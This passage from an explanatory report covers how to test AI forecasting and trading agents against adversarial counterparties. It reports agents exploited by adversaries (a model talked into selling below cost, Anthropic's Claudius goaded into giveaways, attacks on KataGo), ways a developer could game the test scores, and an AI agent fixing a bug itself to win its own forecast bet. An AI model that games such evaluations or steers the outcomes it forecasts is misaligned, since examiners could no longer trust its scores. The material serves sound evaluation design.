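which is a third less than the market's. The AI system's mistakes are larger, but they partly cancel the market's because they fall on different questions. If the system had instead copied the price and added random noise, it would have repeated all of the market's errors, and the best weight for it would have been zero.

The AI system in this example has an Alpha Score of −0.01. Its average squared disagreement with the price is 0.03, so proportional bets would earn it 0.02 per question before costs. Fees could easily turn that into a loss. An examiner who looked only at profit after fees, or only at the Alpha Score, might discard a system that could improve the market's forecasts by a third. The more direct test is whether combining the system's forecast with the price improves predictions on new questions. Vaticinus Research ran this test on ForecastBench,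 the live question set, and found almost no improvement from most AI models. This result may differ from Bridgewater's because the questions were different, or because Bridgewater's system searches more thoroughly.

### Separating judgement from trading skill

A better experiment would record a probability from every AI system for every available question, at the same moment and before any system trades. The examiner could then score the forecasts against the price, including on questions where a system chose not to bet. Ding and colleagues collected and released data of this kind, so others can recalculate the World Cup returns under any fixed staking rule.

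The next step would be to exchange forecasts between systems. Each system would choose stakes twice, once using its own probabilities and once using another system's, with the same prices, fees and starting money. If a system made money with its own forecasts but others lost money with them, its advantage would come from its staking. If its forecasts were profitable whichever system used them, the advantage would come from the forecasts. Gu and colleagues did half of this when they held the forecasts fixed and varied the staking rule, but they set the stakes by formula instead of letting the models choose them.

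Luck would still affect the results if the bets were on real events. An examiner could remove most of it in a simulated market by setting the true probabilities and giving each system only partial information about them. The examiner could then calculate the expected profit of every bet as *s*(*t* − *b* − *k*), without waiting for an outcome or averaging over thousands of bets. Such a market could show whether a system stakes too much, trades when fees exceed its advantage, or bets against people who evidently know more, but not whether it understands elections or the weather.

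## How AI systems fare against counterparties who look for their mistakes

An AI system that trades on an exchange can avoid any market it doesn't understand. A system that quotes prices to anyone who asks, negotiates a contract or runs a shop lets the other side decide whether to deal. People who know more than it does will deal only when its price is wrong in their favour. Even with the best forecast its information allows, the system will lose money unless it also considers who is likely to accept its price.

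### Why a fair price loses money

The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of adverse selection in 1985. In a simple version, an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 100. A market maker always offers both to buy and to sell it, and deals with one trader at a time. 20% of traders know the asset's value, so they buy if it is 100 and sell if it is 0. The other 80% trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and are equally likely to buy or sell.

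The market maker cannot tell the two kinds of trader apart, but each order is evidence about the asset. If the asset is worth 100, the chance that the next trader buys is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it is worth 0, only uninformed traders buy, and the chance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the asset is worth 100, given that someone wants to buy it, is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

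An asset that a trader wants to buy is therefore worth 60 on average, and by the same reasoning, one that a trader wants to sell is worth 40. The market maker breaks even by selling at 60 and buying at 40, because it then loses 40 to each informed trader (20% of traders) and gains an average of 10 from each uninformed trader (80%), and 0.2 × 40 = 0.8 × 10. *Robust Market Making* (2025) describes the gap between the two prices as compensation that ordinary traders pay the market maker for its losses to informed ones.

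Suppose an AI system correctly gives each value a 50% chance and offers to buy or sell at 50. It breaks even against uninformed traders, but each informed trader takes 50 from it, so it loses an average of 10 per trade. Its forecast is the best available before an order arrives, but it ignores the information in the order itself. A system that accounts for informed traders but underestimates their share at 10% will offer to buy at 45 and sell at 55, and will lose an average of 5 per trade.

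Some tests rule out this protection through forced betting, which allows only one price for both buying and selling. The best possible quote is then 50, and the system cannot avoid the loss of 10. An examiner who counted all of that loss as error would be blaming the system for an effect of the rules.

A market maker should also update its prices after each trade. After one purchase, the probability that the asset is worth 100 has risen to 0.6, so the break-even prices are now 50 to buy and about 69 to sell. After three purchases in a row, the asset is worth about 77 on average. If the system is still selling at 60, someone with no inside knowledge can make about 17 on average by counting the trades and buying. The system saw the same trades, so this loss would be entirely its own error.

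### Optiver's trading exam

Professional market makers spend much of their time dealing with counterparties who look for their mistakes. Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* describes how one of the firm's traders, Quintin Brown, gave language models Optiver's intern exam and then a mock assessment for traders six months into the job. The article is undated but was online by late May 2026, and its text identifies the models only as recent or older.

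The models did roughly as well as people on the intern exam, where the median intern scores 61%. In simulated market-making games, they could calculate a fair value, recognise when a better-informed trader might be taking advantage of them, and describe how to adjust their prices in response.

Even after correctly identifying an informed counterparty, models sometimes traded with it at prices that implied a loss. In the example above, this would mean selling the asset for 60 despite knowing that the buyer is informed and the asset is therefore worth 100. Optiver also repeatedly saw a model change its price after one piece of news, trade on it, and then fail to change its price again when more news arrived, which lets an opponent profit from the stale quote.

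Other mistakes came from too much caution. The models often traded less than they should have, or gave up a profitable trade to hedge (reduce their exposure to risk). A counterparty gains nothing when a model refuses a good deal, so a test that measured only the counterparty's winnings would miss these mistakes.

Recent models did better than older ones on the six-month assessment but worse than Optiver's traders. Optiver was describing its own exam, and the article does not give the number of losing trades or their cost. The article is good evidence that the fault exists, but it can't show how common it is or whether the newest models still have it.

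### Working out what other traders know

A market maker who recognises an informed trader still has to work out what that trader knows. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested this ability in markets where three AI traders bet on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The answer depended on whether sales had been high in each of three countries, and each trader knew only part of this. The traders took turns trading with a market scoring rule, the automated trader that always quotes a price. The prompt listed how far each possible trade would move the price, so the traders did not have to calculate it.

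Together the traders always had enough information to know the answer. Galanis also worked out what a perfect reasoner would infer from each trade, which gives a standard for judging the agents. The first markets, in January 2026, used eight mostly small models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Difficulty | Condition for "yes" | Actual sales | What each trader knew | Median final price of the right answer |
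|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | High in at least two countries | High in all three | One country | Almost 1 |
| Medium | High in all three | High in two | One country | Almost 1 |
| Hard | High in all three | High in all three | One country | 0.73 |
| Very hard | High in exactly two | High in all three | The two other countries | 0.50 |

The very hard version is a form of a well-known logic puzzle. The first trader knows the figures for countries B and C, the second for A and C, and the third for A and B. Each sees two high figures, so the answer is "no" if the figure that trader can't see is also high and "yes" if it is low.

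1. The first trader cannot tell which, and sets the price at 0.50. If B and C had both been low, the first trader would have known that the answer was "no" and set the price at 0. Everyone therefore learns that at least one of B and C is high.
2. The second trader also cannot tell, and leaves the price at 0.50.
3. The third trader considers what the second would have done if C had been low. The second would have seen the low figure, concluded from the first trade that B was high, and moved the price to 1. Since that did not happen, C must be high. All three figures are high, the answer is "no", and the third trader should move the price to 0.

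Most agents did not manage this, though the models could describe the original puzzle fairly accurately when asked separately. People in experiments show a similar limit, usually managing about two steps of reasoning about what others think.

In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models found the right answer more often than the earlier ones in the three easier versions, but failed about as often in the very hard version. When they failed, their prices were near 0.50 instead of strongly favouring the wrong answer, which made the failures less profitable to exploit. A trader who reasoned correctly could still buy "no" for about 0.50 and make about 0.50 per contract, but would make 0.95 in a market that gave "no" a 5% chance.

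A price of 0.50 may also be a reasonable response to unreliable partners. The third trader's inference works only if the second trader reasoned correctly. If the second trader would have left the price at 0.50 whatever it saw, the third learns nothing from its inaction. The experiment therefore measures how well a group of agents reasons together. To test one agent, an examiner could replace the other two with a program that always trades as the theory prescribes, and tell the agent about the replacement.

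### Whether decisions follow stated probabilities

Optiver's models could describe the right response without carrying it out. In KellyBench, a football-betting experiment, some models wrote code for a staking rule but never used it. If a system's decisions have little to do with the probabilities it states, testing one is a poor way to assess the other.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, examined how models' judgements of likelihood relate to their decisions in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 500 cases per area and asked nine models 16 separate questions about each case. Three questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision that depended on it. They then tried to explain all of a model's answers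 about a case with a single number, which they interpreted as its degree of belief.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Simply asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full estimate. Weaker models were much less predictable.

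The study also gave models the same decision in three forms: an instruction to act if the probability was above one third, a statement that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it did not. In all three, acting only when the probability is above one third gives the best average result. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to using this threshold, but weaker models changed their threshold with the wording and often required a higher probability to accept the bet.

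Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain that reluctance. The reluctance still matters to an examiner who uses bets to find out what a model would do for a doctor. A model that states a probability of 40% but refuses the bet gives up an expected gain of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points, yet it might make the right decision about the same patient if the question did not mention betting. Because framing can change the result, an examiner should record both a probability and a decision, with the question framed as it will be in actual use.

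It is best to collect a model's probability and its decision in the same session. In tests with two models, about half the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case came from which line of reasoning it happened to start with. If an examiner asks for the probability in one session and the decision in another, a mismatch may only reflect a different line of reasoning in the second session.

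These results are more encouraging than Optiver's, but the tasks were easier in one respect. Each of Smolin and Wilder's questions called for a single decision, with no counterparty to react to it. Optiver's models had to revise their prices repeatedly while other traders responded. A model might therefore act on its beliefs reliably in a single decision but less reliably in a long series of them.

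### Bargaining with a stronger agent

In a negotiation, a counterparty can profit by persuading an AI agent to accept a bad deal. In *Profit is the Red Team*, for example, an attacker got GPT-OSS-120B to settle for less than its own costs. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) tested how much an agent loses by being weaker than its opponent. AI buyers and sellers haggled over real products, including phones, cars and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and every buyer had a budget.

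Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared three weaker models with it, using 39 negotiations that every pairing completed:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
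| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

The weak sellers did worst even though they knew the wholesale cost and their opponents did not, so a lack of information cannot explain their losses. The table also understates the effect on them because it shows the fall in the sale price. The goods cost the sellers the same in every pairing, so their profits must have fallen by a larger percentage than the price did.

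Some agents made errors that were clear without comparing them to a stronger model. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller, despite instructions to do neither. o3 did so in 2.7% and 0.5% of cases. Buyers with large budgets sometimes paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it, although they had been told to keep it private unless necessary.

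All of these models are now old, so the size of their losses is a poor guide to how much current models would lose. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 got better prices than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers, and that pattern is more likely to last. How badly an agent does therefore depends partly on its counterparty. An agent that a company tested against last year's models could do badly against customers who use this year's.

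### False information

An opponent can also mislead an AI system by controlling what it reads. Dai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Hallucination Costs Millions*, tested 17 models on 178 questions about cryptocurrency, a field with many scams and a lot of deliberate misinformation. The models could use 23 tools, including web search and services that read transactions from the blockchain, the public record of all transfers. Dai and colleagues kept only questions that could be answered with these tools.

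The best model, GPT-5, answered 67.4% correctly. Junior analysts with the same access averaged 80%, though that average comes from 16 people who answered a tenth of the questions. Web search accounted for 55.5% of the models' tool use, even where a more reliable source had the answer. Since the models could always get the facts, choosing a poor source was an error of judgement. But the score does not distinguish wrong answers caused by a scammer's false claim from those caused by a simple mistake in using a tool. Most of the researchers work for a company that develops AI for cryptocurrency markets.

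*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models trade on four versions of past cryptocurrency prices: the real prices, prices with added random noise, prices with added misleading trends, and prices with added false signals designed to fool common trading strategies. The score combined profit with measures of risk.

Seven of the models scored between 32 and 34 out of 100 in every version. They probably traded very little or followed a fixed plan regardless of prices, so the false signals did not affect them. Gemma3-27B scored highest on real prices, at 62.7, but fell to 34.2 when the prices were noisy. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 traded actively and stayed within a range of 2.5 points, but their scores of about 47 were well below Gemma's best. The benchmark has only six trading tasks, so the ranking of individual models may depend heavily on chance.

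An examiner should not reward a system just for avoiding losses, as the seven unaffected models show. In the Glosten–Milgrom example, a market maker could avoid every loss by offering to buy at 0 and sell at 100, but it would be useless to anyone who wanted to trade. The test should include adversaries and some honest customers, and the system's score should include what it earns from the honest customers.

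### A shop whose customers wanted discounts

In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, where most of the customers were Anthropic staff. In *Project Vend*, the developer Willison identifies the model as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and quotes its instructions to make a profit and stay solvent. The AI shopkeeper, which Anthropic named Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers over Slack.

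Customers asked Claudius, Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, for discounts. It handed out numerous discount codes and let other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount in a shop where 99% of customers were staff, Claudius replied that this was an excellent point, but Anthropic reports that it did not reliably learn from such mistakes. Anthropic's report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), notes that employees had also goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

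The customers didn't need secret knowledge to do this, since a shopkeeper who knows what a cube cost can see that selling it for less loses money. The difference between the cost and the sale price showed immediately whether a deal lost money, so the test didn't need a judge or a later outcome. Many of the customers worked on AI and some were deliberately making mischief, so they weren't a random sample of shoppers, but this made them better adversaries.

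In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager named Seymour Cash, which set business goals and approved strategies. According to the news site The Decoder, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. These figures compare one shop at two times, so the fall can't be credited to the manager alone. Adversarial customers may also have had less reason to keep trying once the trick was familiar.

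### The flaw in superhuman Go programs

The best-known example of an exploitable flaw in a very strong system comes from the board game Go. By 2022 the best programs had been far better than any human player for several years. That year Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest. The attacking program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how that copy would respond to each candidate move.

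The first attack on the Go program KataGo exploited a technicality in computer scoring rules. It led KataGo to end the game when KataGo appeared to be far ahead but those rules gave the attacker the win. Many Go players did not regard this as a real defeat. A later attack worked by capturing stones. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. This attack won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo had enough time to play at a superhuman level.

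The attacker was not good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it. People could also learn its method. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The method also worked against other leading programs.

KataGo's rating came from games against opponents who were trying to play good Go, and such opponents hardly ever create these rings. Millions more such games might never have revealed the flaw. An opponent rewarded only for winning found it and could then use it in game after game. A forecaster's average score can also hide a flaw if the questions rarely expose it.

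Repairing the flaw was harder than finding it. In 2024 several of the same researchers tested three defences. They trained KataGo on positions that people had constructed to resemble the attack, alternated between training new attackers and training the program to resist them, and built a Go program on a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. A system that resists one opponent's attacks may therefore still have the underlying weakness, so an examiner should test a repair with a new opponent.

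### When the opponent simply knew more

Both players in Go see the whole board, so KataGo had all the information it needed to find the right move. A forecaster who loses a bet may have lacked information that the counterparty had. If the counterparty had read a confidential report, its profit may show only that the report was useful.

When the counterparty stakes in proportion to the error, its profit can be separated into the part that comes from poor judgement and the part that comes from missing information. Let *p* be the AI system's stated probability, *t* the true probability given everything the counterparty knows, and *m* the best probability anyone could give with only the AI system's information. Then

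average of (*p* − *t*)² = (*p* − *m*)² + average of (*m* − *t*)²

The left side is the counterparty's average profit from staking *p* − *t*. The first term on the right is the loss from the system's own error. The second is the value of the information the system lacked, which better judgement would not reduce.

Suppose an AI system and a counterparty bet on whether a shipment will arrive on time. Only the counterparty has seen the shipping log, which implies a chance of either 0.80 or 0.40, and the two are equally common across many such shipments. Without the log, the right estimate is 0.60, but the system says 0.70. The counterparty's average profit is half of 0.10² plus half of 0.30², or 0.05. Of this, 0.10² = 0.01 comes from the system's error and 0.04 from the log. A system with perfect judgement would still have lost 0.04 without the log, so most of the counterparty's profit doesn't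 measure how well the system reasons.

In practice nobody knows *m*, but an examiner can estimate the two parts by running the same kind of bet with the information distributed differently:

| Who sees the log | Counterparty's profit if the AI system always says 0.70 | What the profit measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.01 | The system's error in using public information |
| Only the counterparty | 0.05 | That error plus the value of the log |
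| Both sides | 0.05 | The system's failure to use the log |

The counterparty makes a profit of 0.05 in both cases, but the profit is due to the system's error only when the system has the log too. A good forecaster with the log would say 0.80 or 0.40, depending on what the log shows, and lose nothing. When only the counterparty has the log, 0.60 is the best forecast the system could give. These figures assume that the counterparty uses its information perfectly. A weaker counterparty would win less, and the test would then underestimate the system's error.

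The examiner should assign shipments to the three conditions at random, so that one condition does not get the easier questions. Both sides also need the same tools and time. Failing to look up a published timetable is an error only if the system has web search. Before interpreting a loss in the condition where both sides see the log, the examiner should check that the system can read the log by asking it a few factual questions about the contents.

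Two parties with the same facts about the shipment may still know different amounts about each other. The Go attacker had practised at length against KataGo, while KataGo had no practice against the attacker. KataGo's mistakes still count against it, because the board showed that its stones were in danger. But the attacker's preparation affects how much danger to expect in use, where few opponents may be able to practise as much. An examiner can also test the effect of preparation by comparing a counterparty that has studied the system's past answers with one that has not.

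Another variation tests whether the system accounts for adverse selection. The system can quote separate buying and selling prices or refuse to deal. The examiner shows the counterparty the log in half the rounds, gives it no extra information in the rest, and truthfully tells the system which kind of round it is in. The system's forecast should be the same in both, but it should set its prices further apart when the counterparty has seen the log. If that counterparty trades only to make a profit, the system should often decline to trade.

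## Can the result be manipulated?

A betting test assumes that the counterparty wants to make money and that no participant can control the outcome. But a company whose AI system competes against a market price may be willing to lose money to make that price wrong, and someone who has bet on tomorrow's temperature may be able to tamper with the thermometer. The tested system can also avoid losses without forecasting any better. An opponent that makes the same mistakes as the system will not find those mistakes.

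### Traders who push a price

Many tests compare an AI system with a market price, so anyone who can move the price can change the result. The cost is easiest to calculate for an automated market scoring rule. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a version in which each trader receives the logarithmic score for the new price and pays the score for the old one. Someone who moves the price from *p* to *r* therefore gains

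*b* ln(*r*/*p*) if the event happens, and *b* ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not

where a negative number is a loss. The market's sponsor chooses *b*, the liquidity. The higher it is, the more money a trader needs to move the price.

With a liquidity of 100, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.80 means buying 138.6 contracts for a total of 91.6. If the event happens, the contracts pay 138.6 and the trader gains 47.0. If it doesn't, the trader loses the whole 91.6. If 0.50 was the right price, the two outcomes are equally likely and the average loss is 22.3. Other pushes from 0.50 cost more or less:

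| New price | Loss if the event does not happen | Gain if it happens | Average loss if 0.50 was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.65 | 35.7 | 26.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.80 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 22.3 |
| 0.95 | 230.3 | 64.2 | 83.0 |

Small pushes are very cheap. Moving the price by 0.30 costs about 44 times as much, on average, as moving it by 0.05.

A trader who knows that 0.50 is right can push the price back from 0.80 and expect to gain 22.3, exactly what the manipulator expects to lose. To keep the price at 0.80, the manipulator has to pay again each time someone does this. Under Hanson's rule, the sponsor's loss depends only on the first and last prices, not on the number of trades, and in this example it is never more than 69.3.

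*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that manipulators can make prices more accurate. In its model, a manipulator wants the price to reach some target, and the other traders are uncertain what the target is. Those traders correct for the push they expect on average, so that part has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part causes pricing errors that informed traders can profit from, which gives people a reason to become informed. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Overcoming Bias, compares manipulators to noise traders, whose trades have nothing to do with an asset's value. The post predicts that a real-money market that almost anyone can join will become more accurate as the number of rich interests known to want to manipulate it grows.

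Early laboratory experiments found little harm from manipulation. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues gave some traders a bonus for misleading people who watched the market and guessed an asset's value. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate. In a 2006 experiment, some traders earned more if the typical price was higher, but the other traders knew the direction of the bias and corrected for it.

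*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) points out that those manipulators still bore their trading losses, and describes an experiment in which the manipulator did not. Eight traders each had 300 units of money and a clue, correct two thirds of the time, about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. The manipulator knew the true value and had 1,200 units, a third of the money in the market, but earned money only when observers backed the wrong value.

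In two of Deck and colleagues' sessions without manipulators, the correlations between average prices and the best estimate from all the clues were 0.69 and 0.59. In a session with a manipulator in 16 of the 20 trading periods, the correlation was 0.02. They ran only one session of each kind and deliberately favoured the manipulator, so the experiment is evidence that a rich and determined manipulator can make prices useless, but not that this happens often.

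### A field experiment on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran the largest test outside the laboratory, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* For each of 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade in a play currency, they randomly chose whether to push the price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5, or leave it alone. Each push cost at most 200 units, which users could convert at the time into a $2 charitable donation.

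The pushes opened a 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets. Other traders closed 25% of the gap within a week, 31% within 30 days and 44% within 60 days, so more than half of it remained after two months.

Rasooly and Rozzi explain this with a model in which traders treat the price as evidence. Someone who sees 55% instead of 50% may conclude that other traders know something they don't, and then has less reason to push the price back. If traders relied entirely on the price, nobody would ever reverse the push. In line with this model, markets with more traders reversed 33% of the push in a week, against 17% in markets with fewer. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus reversed 47%, against 23% for the others. The statistical evidence for both differences is fairly weak.

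The play currency probably doesn't explain the result. In a smaller follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi used markets with a currency that users could exchange for dollars. They spent an average of $15.72 to move each price by 4 points, and prices had again only partly recovered several days later.

These results do not directly contradict Hanson and Oprea, whose model assumes that traders know a manipulator may be present. Manifold's traders had no such warning, and they could make little profit by correcting a 5-point error. The average market also had only 27 traders when the price was pushed. The evidence suggests that small markets are vulnerable to small, secret attacks, even though large markets resist conspicuous ones well. An AI system that copies market prices would also copy these errors.

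### Wealthy traders

Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges that limited each person to a few thousand dollars, but some newer exchanges accept bets of millions. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with 100 well-informed traders and one rich trader who always valued the contract 0.10 too high. The rich trader needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error.

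That figure is not a general threshold. Smart and colleagues also derived a formula in which the error in the price equals the rich trader's share of the money multiplied by the error in their valuation. With 40% of the money and a valuation 0.10 too high, the price is off by 0.04. A trader who insisted on a price 0.30 too high would cause the same error with about 13% of the money.

The simulated price recovered more slowly when the other traders were slow to change their minds or gave a lot of weight to the market price. If they followed the price completely, it swung back and forth.

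A large bet that moves the price isn't necessarily manipulation. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader who temporarily raised the price by betting $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024, but Trump did win. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) describes an experiment in which suspicion alone led managers to make worse decisions, because they trusted prices too little even when there was no manipulation.

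### People who can influence or decide the outcome

A trader who controls the outcome can avoid losing money. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses a market in which two people, Alice and Bob, each vote yes or no, and a contract pays the share of yes votes. The price starts at 0.50. Alice trades first, then Bob may trade, and then they both vote.

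If Alice thinks Bob is likely enough to trade, and to lean towards yes, she moves the price to exactly 0.80. Bob then moves it to 1, and they both vote yes, whatever they privately believe. With a liquidity of 100, Alice gains 47.0 and Bob gains 22.3, and the total is the most the sponsor can lose. If Alice had pushed the price above 0.80, Bob would have earned more by returning it to 0.50 and voting no. The same trade costs an ordinary manipulator 22.3 on average, but Alice takes no risk as long as Bob trades. An observer can learn very little from the price of 0.80 about what either of them knows.

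A case in Paris in April 2026 shows how easily someone might influence an outcome. Polymarket offered bets on the city's daily temperature. According to DL News, instruments at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded sudden evening temperature spikes on 6 and 15 April, and a handful of new accounts won large sums on those days. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that bets on the two contracts totalled about $1.4 million, and that each drew more than twice the usual amount.

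The French weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police, citing physical findings on one of its instruments. NPR (2026) reported that one trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. People on online forums suggested that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. The police were still investigating at the time, and the suspected tampering had not been proven.

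Bettors can also pressure whoever reports or judges the result. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes death threats from people who wanted its author, a military correspondent, to change a report about an Iranian missile. Their bet depended on whether Iran had struck Israel on a particular day.

An AI agent could have the same kind of influence. If it forecasts that a software project will fix a bug by Friday and has access to the code, it can fix the bug itself. An examiner can exclude questions that any participant can affect, but this also excludes some of the best-informed forecasters. Chakraborty and Das observe that people sometimes know more about an event because they can influence it.

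Another safeguard is to settle each bet using several independent sources. If a temperature contract used the middle reading from three stations, a cheat would have to tamper with two of them. This is harder to do when a judge's opinion settles the bet, since several judges may fall for the same trick.

### The tested system and its developer

A developer can reduce its system's measured losses without improving the forecasts. The simplest way is to quote buying and selling prices that are far apart. Suppose the system forecasts a 70% chance for an event whose true chance is 50%. If it offers to buy at 0.68 and sell at 0.72, an informed counterparty sells to it and makes 0.18 per contract on average. If it offers to buy at 0.50 and sell at 0.90, the counterparty makes nothing on average, although the forecast is just as wrong.

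The examiner can require the system to quote both prices and keep them within, say, 10 points of each other. But an honest system also needs the gap to protect itself from better-informed traders. In the earlier example with 20% informed traders, even a perfect market maker would lose 5 per trade under a 10-point limit. The examiner would have to subtract this unavoidable loss, which is easy to calculate in a simulation but hard to estimate for real customers.

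The system could also refuse to bet on subjects it knows little about. If its forecasts are exact on 60 questions and off by 0.20 on another 40, refusing those 40 gives it a perfect record. An examiner could treat every refusal as an offer to buy or sell at 0.50. If the true chance was 90%, the counterparty would make an average of 0.40 per contract. This discourages evasion, but it also penalises a system that refuses because it correctly recognises that its opponent knows more.

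In a stricter design, the system submits only one probability, and the examiner uses it as the starting price of a market scoring rule that trades on the system's behalf. The system cannot widen the gap between its buying and selling prices or decline a bet. With a liquidity of 100, a counterparty who moves the price from a mistaken 0.70 to the correct 0.50 makes 8.7 on average. But this design doesn't test whether the system can protect itself from informed traders. A single overconfident forecast can also cause a large loss, up to 691 if the system gives 99.9% to something that doesn't happen.

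Collusion can hide the system's losses completely. Suppose an honest counterparty wins 100 points from the system. A developer who secretly controls another counterparty can have it deliberately lose 100 points to the system, which brings the system's net loss to zero. To prevent this, the examiner should recruit the counterparties, pay them a share of what they win, and publish separately how much the system lost to each one, so that one account's losses can't offset another's winnings.

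Publishing the losses separately creates another problem, because the biggest winner among many counterparties may just have been lucky. The examiner can ask that counterparty to bet again on new questions, but independent experts are expensive and a second round adds to the cost. The system must also state its odds first, so that it cannot adapt them to the counterparty's strategy.

A developer can also raise its Alpha Score, which measures the forecast's lead over the market price, by making the price less accurate. If the forecast, the price and the true probability are all 0.50, the score is zero. If the developer pushes the price to 0.64 just before the examiner records it, the expected score rises to 0.14², or about 0.02, which is large enough to detect with about 350 forecasts. At a liquidity of 100, the push would cost about 4.1 per question on average, or roughly 1,400 in total.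 If the units are dollars, an AI company could easily afford it.

An examiner could make pushing the price this way more expensive by averaging the price over several randomly chosen times. But the average would include older prices, so it would usually be less accurate and easier to beat without manipulation.

### Counterparties that share the AI's blind spots

An honest counterparty can still miss most of a system's errors if it makes the same ones. The easiest opponent to find is another language model, perhaps a copy of the one being tested. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such copies make the same mistakes.

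Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, bet on answers to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Each copy started with $100 and kept its winnings from one question to the next. The copies took turns trading through a market scoring rule, for three rounds per question. A copy bet only if its stated confidence in an answer was higher than the price, and it staked more when the difference was larger.

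The correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean identical ones. Begin and colleagues converted this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the number of copies and *ρ* is the correlation. For ten copies this gives 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding copies hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is also about 1.4. In experiments with 5 to 40 copies, the market's accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%, no better than the 70.2% that one copy achieved alone.

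Mixing models helped somewhat. The errors of four models from different developers had a correlation of 0.40. Ten forecasters with that correlation would be worth about 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 2.5. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

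Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers that people or other models prefer. They compared Tulu 3 models before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that preference optimisation matters, because it was the main difference between the versions. Some of the correlation may still come from TruthfulQA, since models trained on similar text are likely to learn the same misconceptions.

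### How shared errors reduce a counterparty's profit

The effect on a betting test follows from the formula for profit. Suppose the system's forecast is off by *e* and the counterparty's by *f*. If the counterparty stakes the difference between the two forecasts, its expected profit is

(*e* − *f*) × *e*

Suppose also that both sets of errors average zero and have the same typical size, with a correlation of *ρ*. The average profit is then (1 − *ρ*) times the average of *e*². A perfectly informed counterparty would earn the full average of *e*². The actual counterparty earns 30% of that if the correlation is 0.70, and 60% if it is 0.40.

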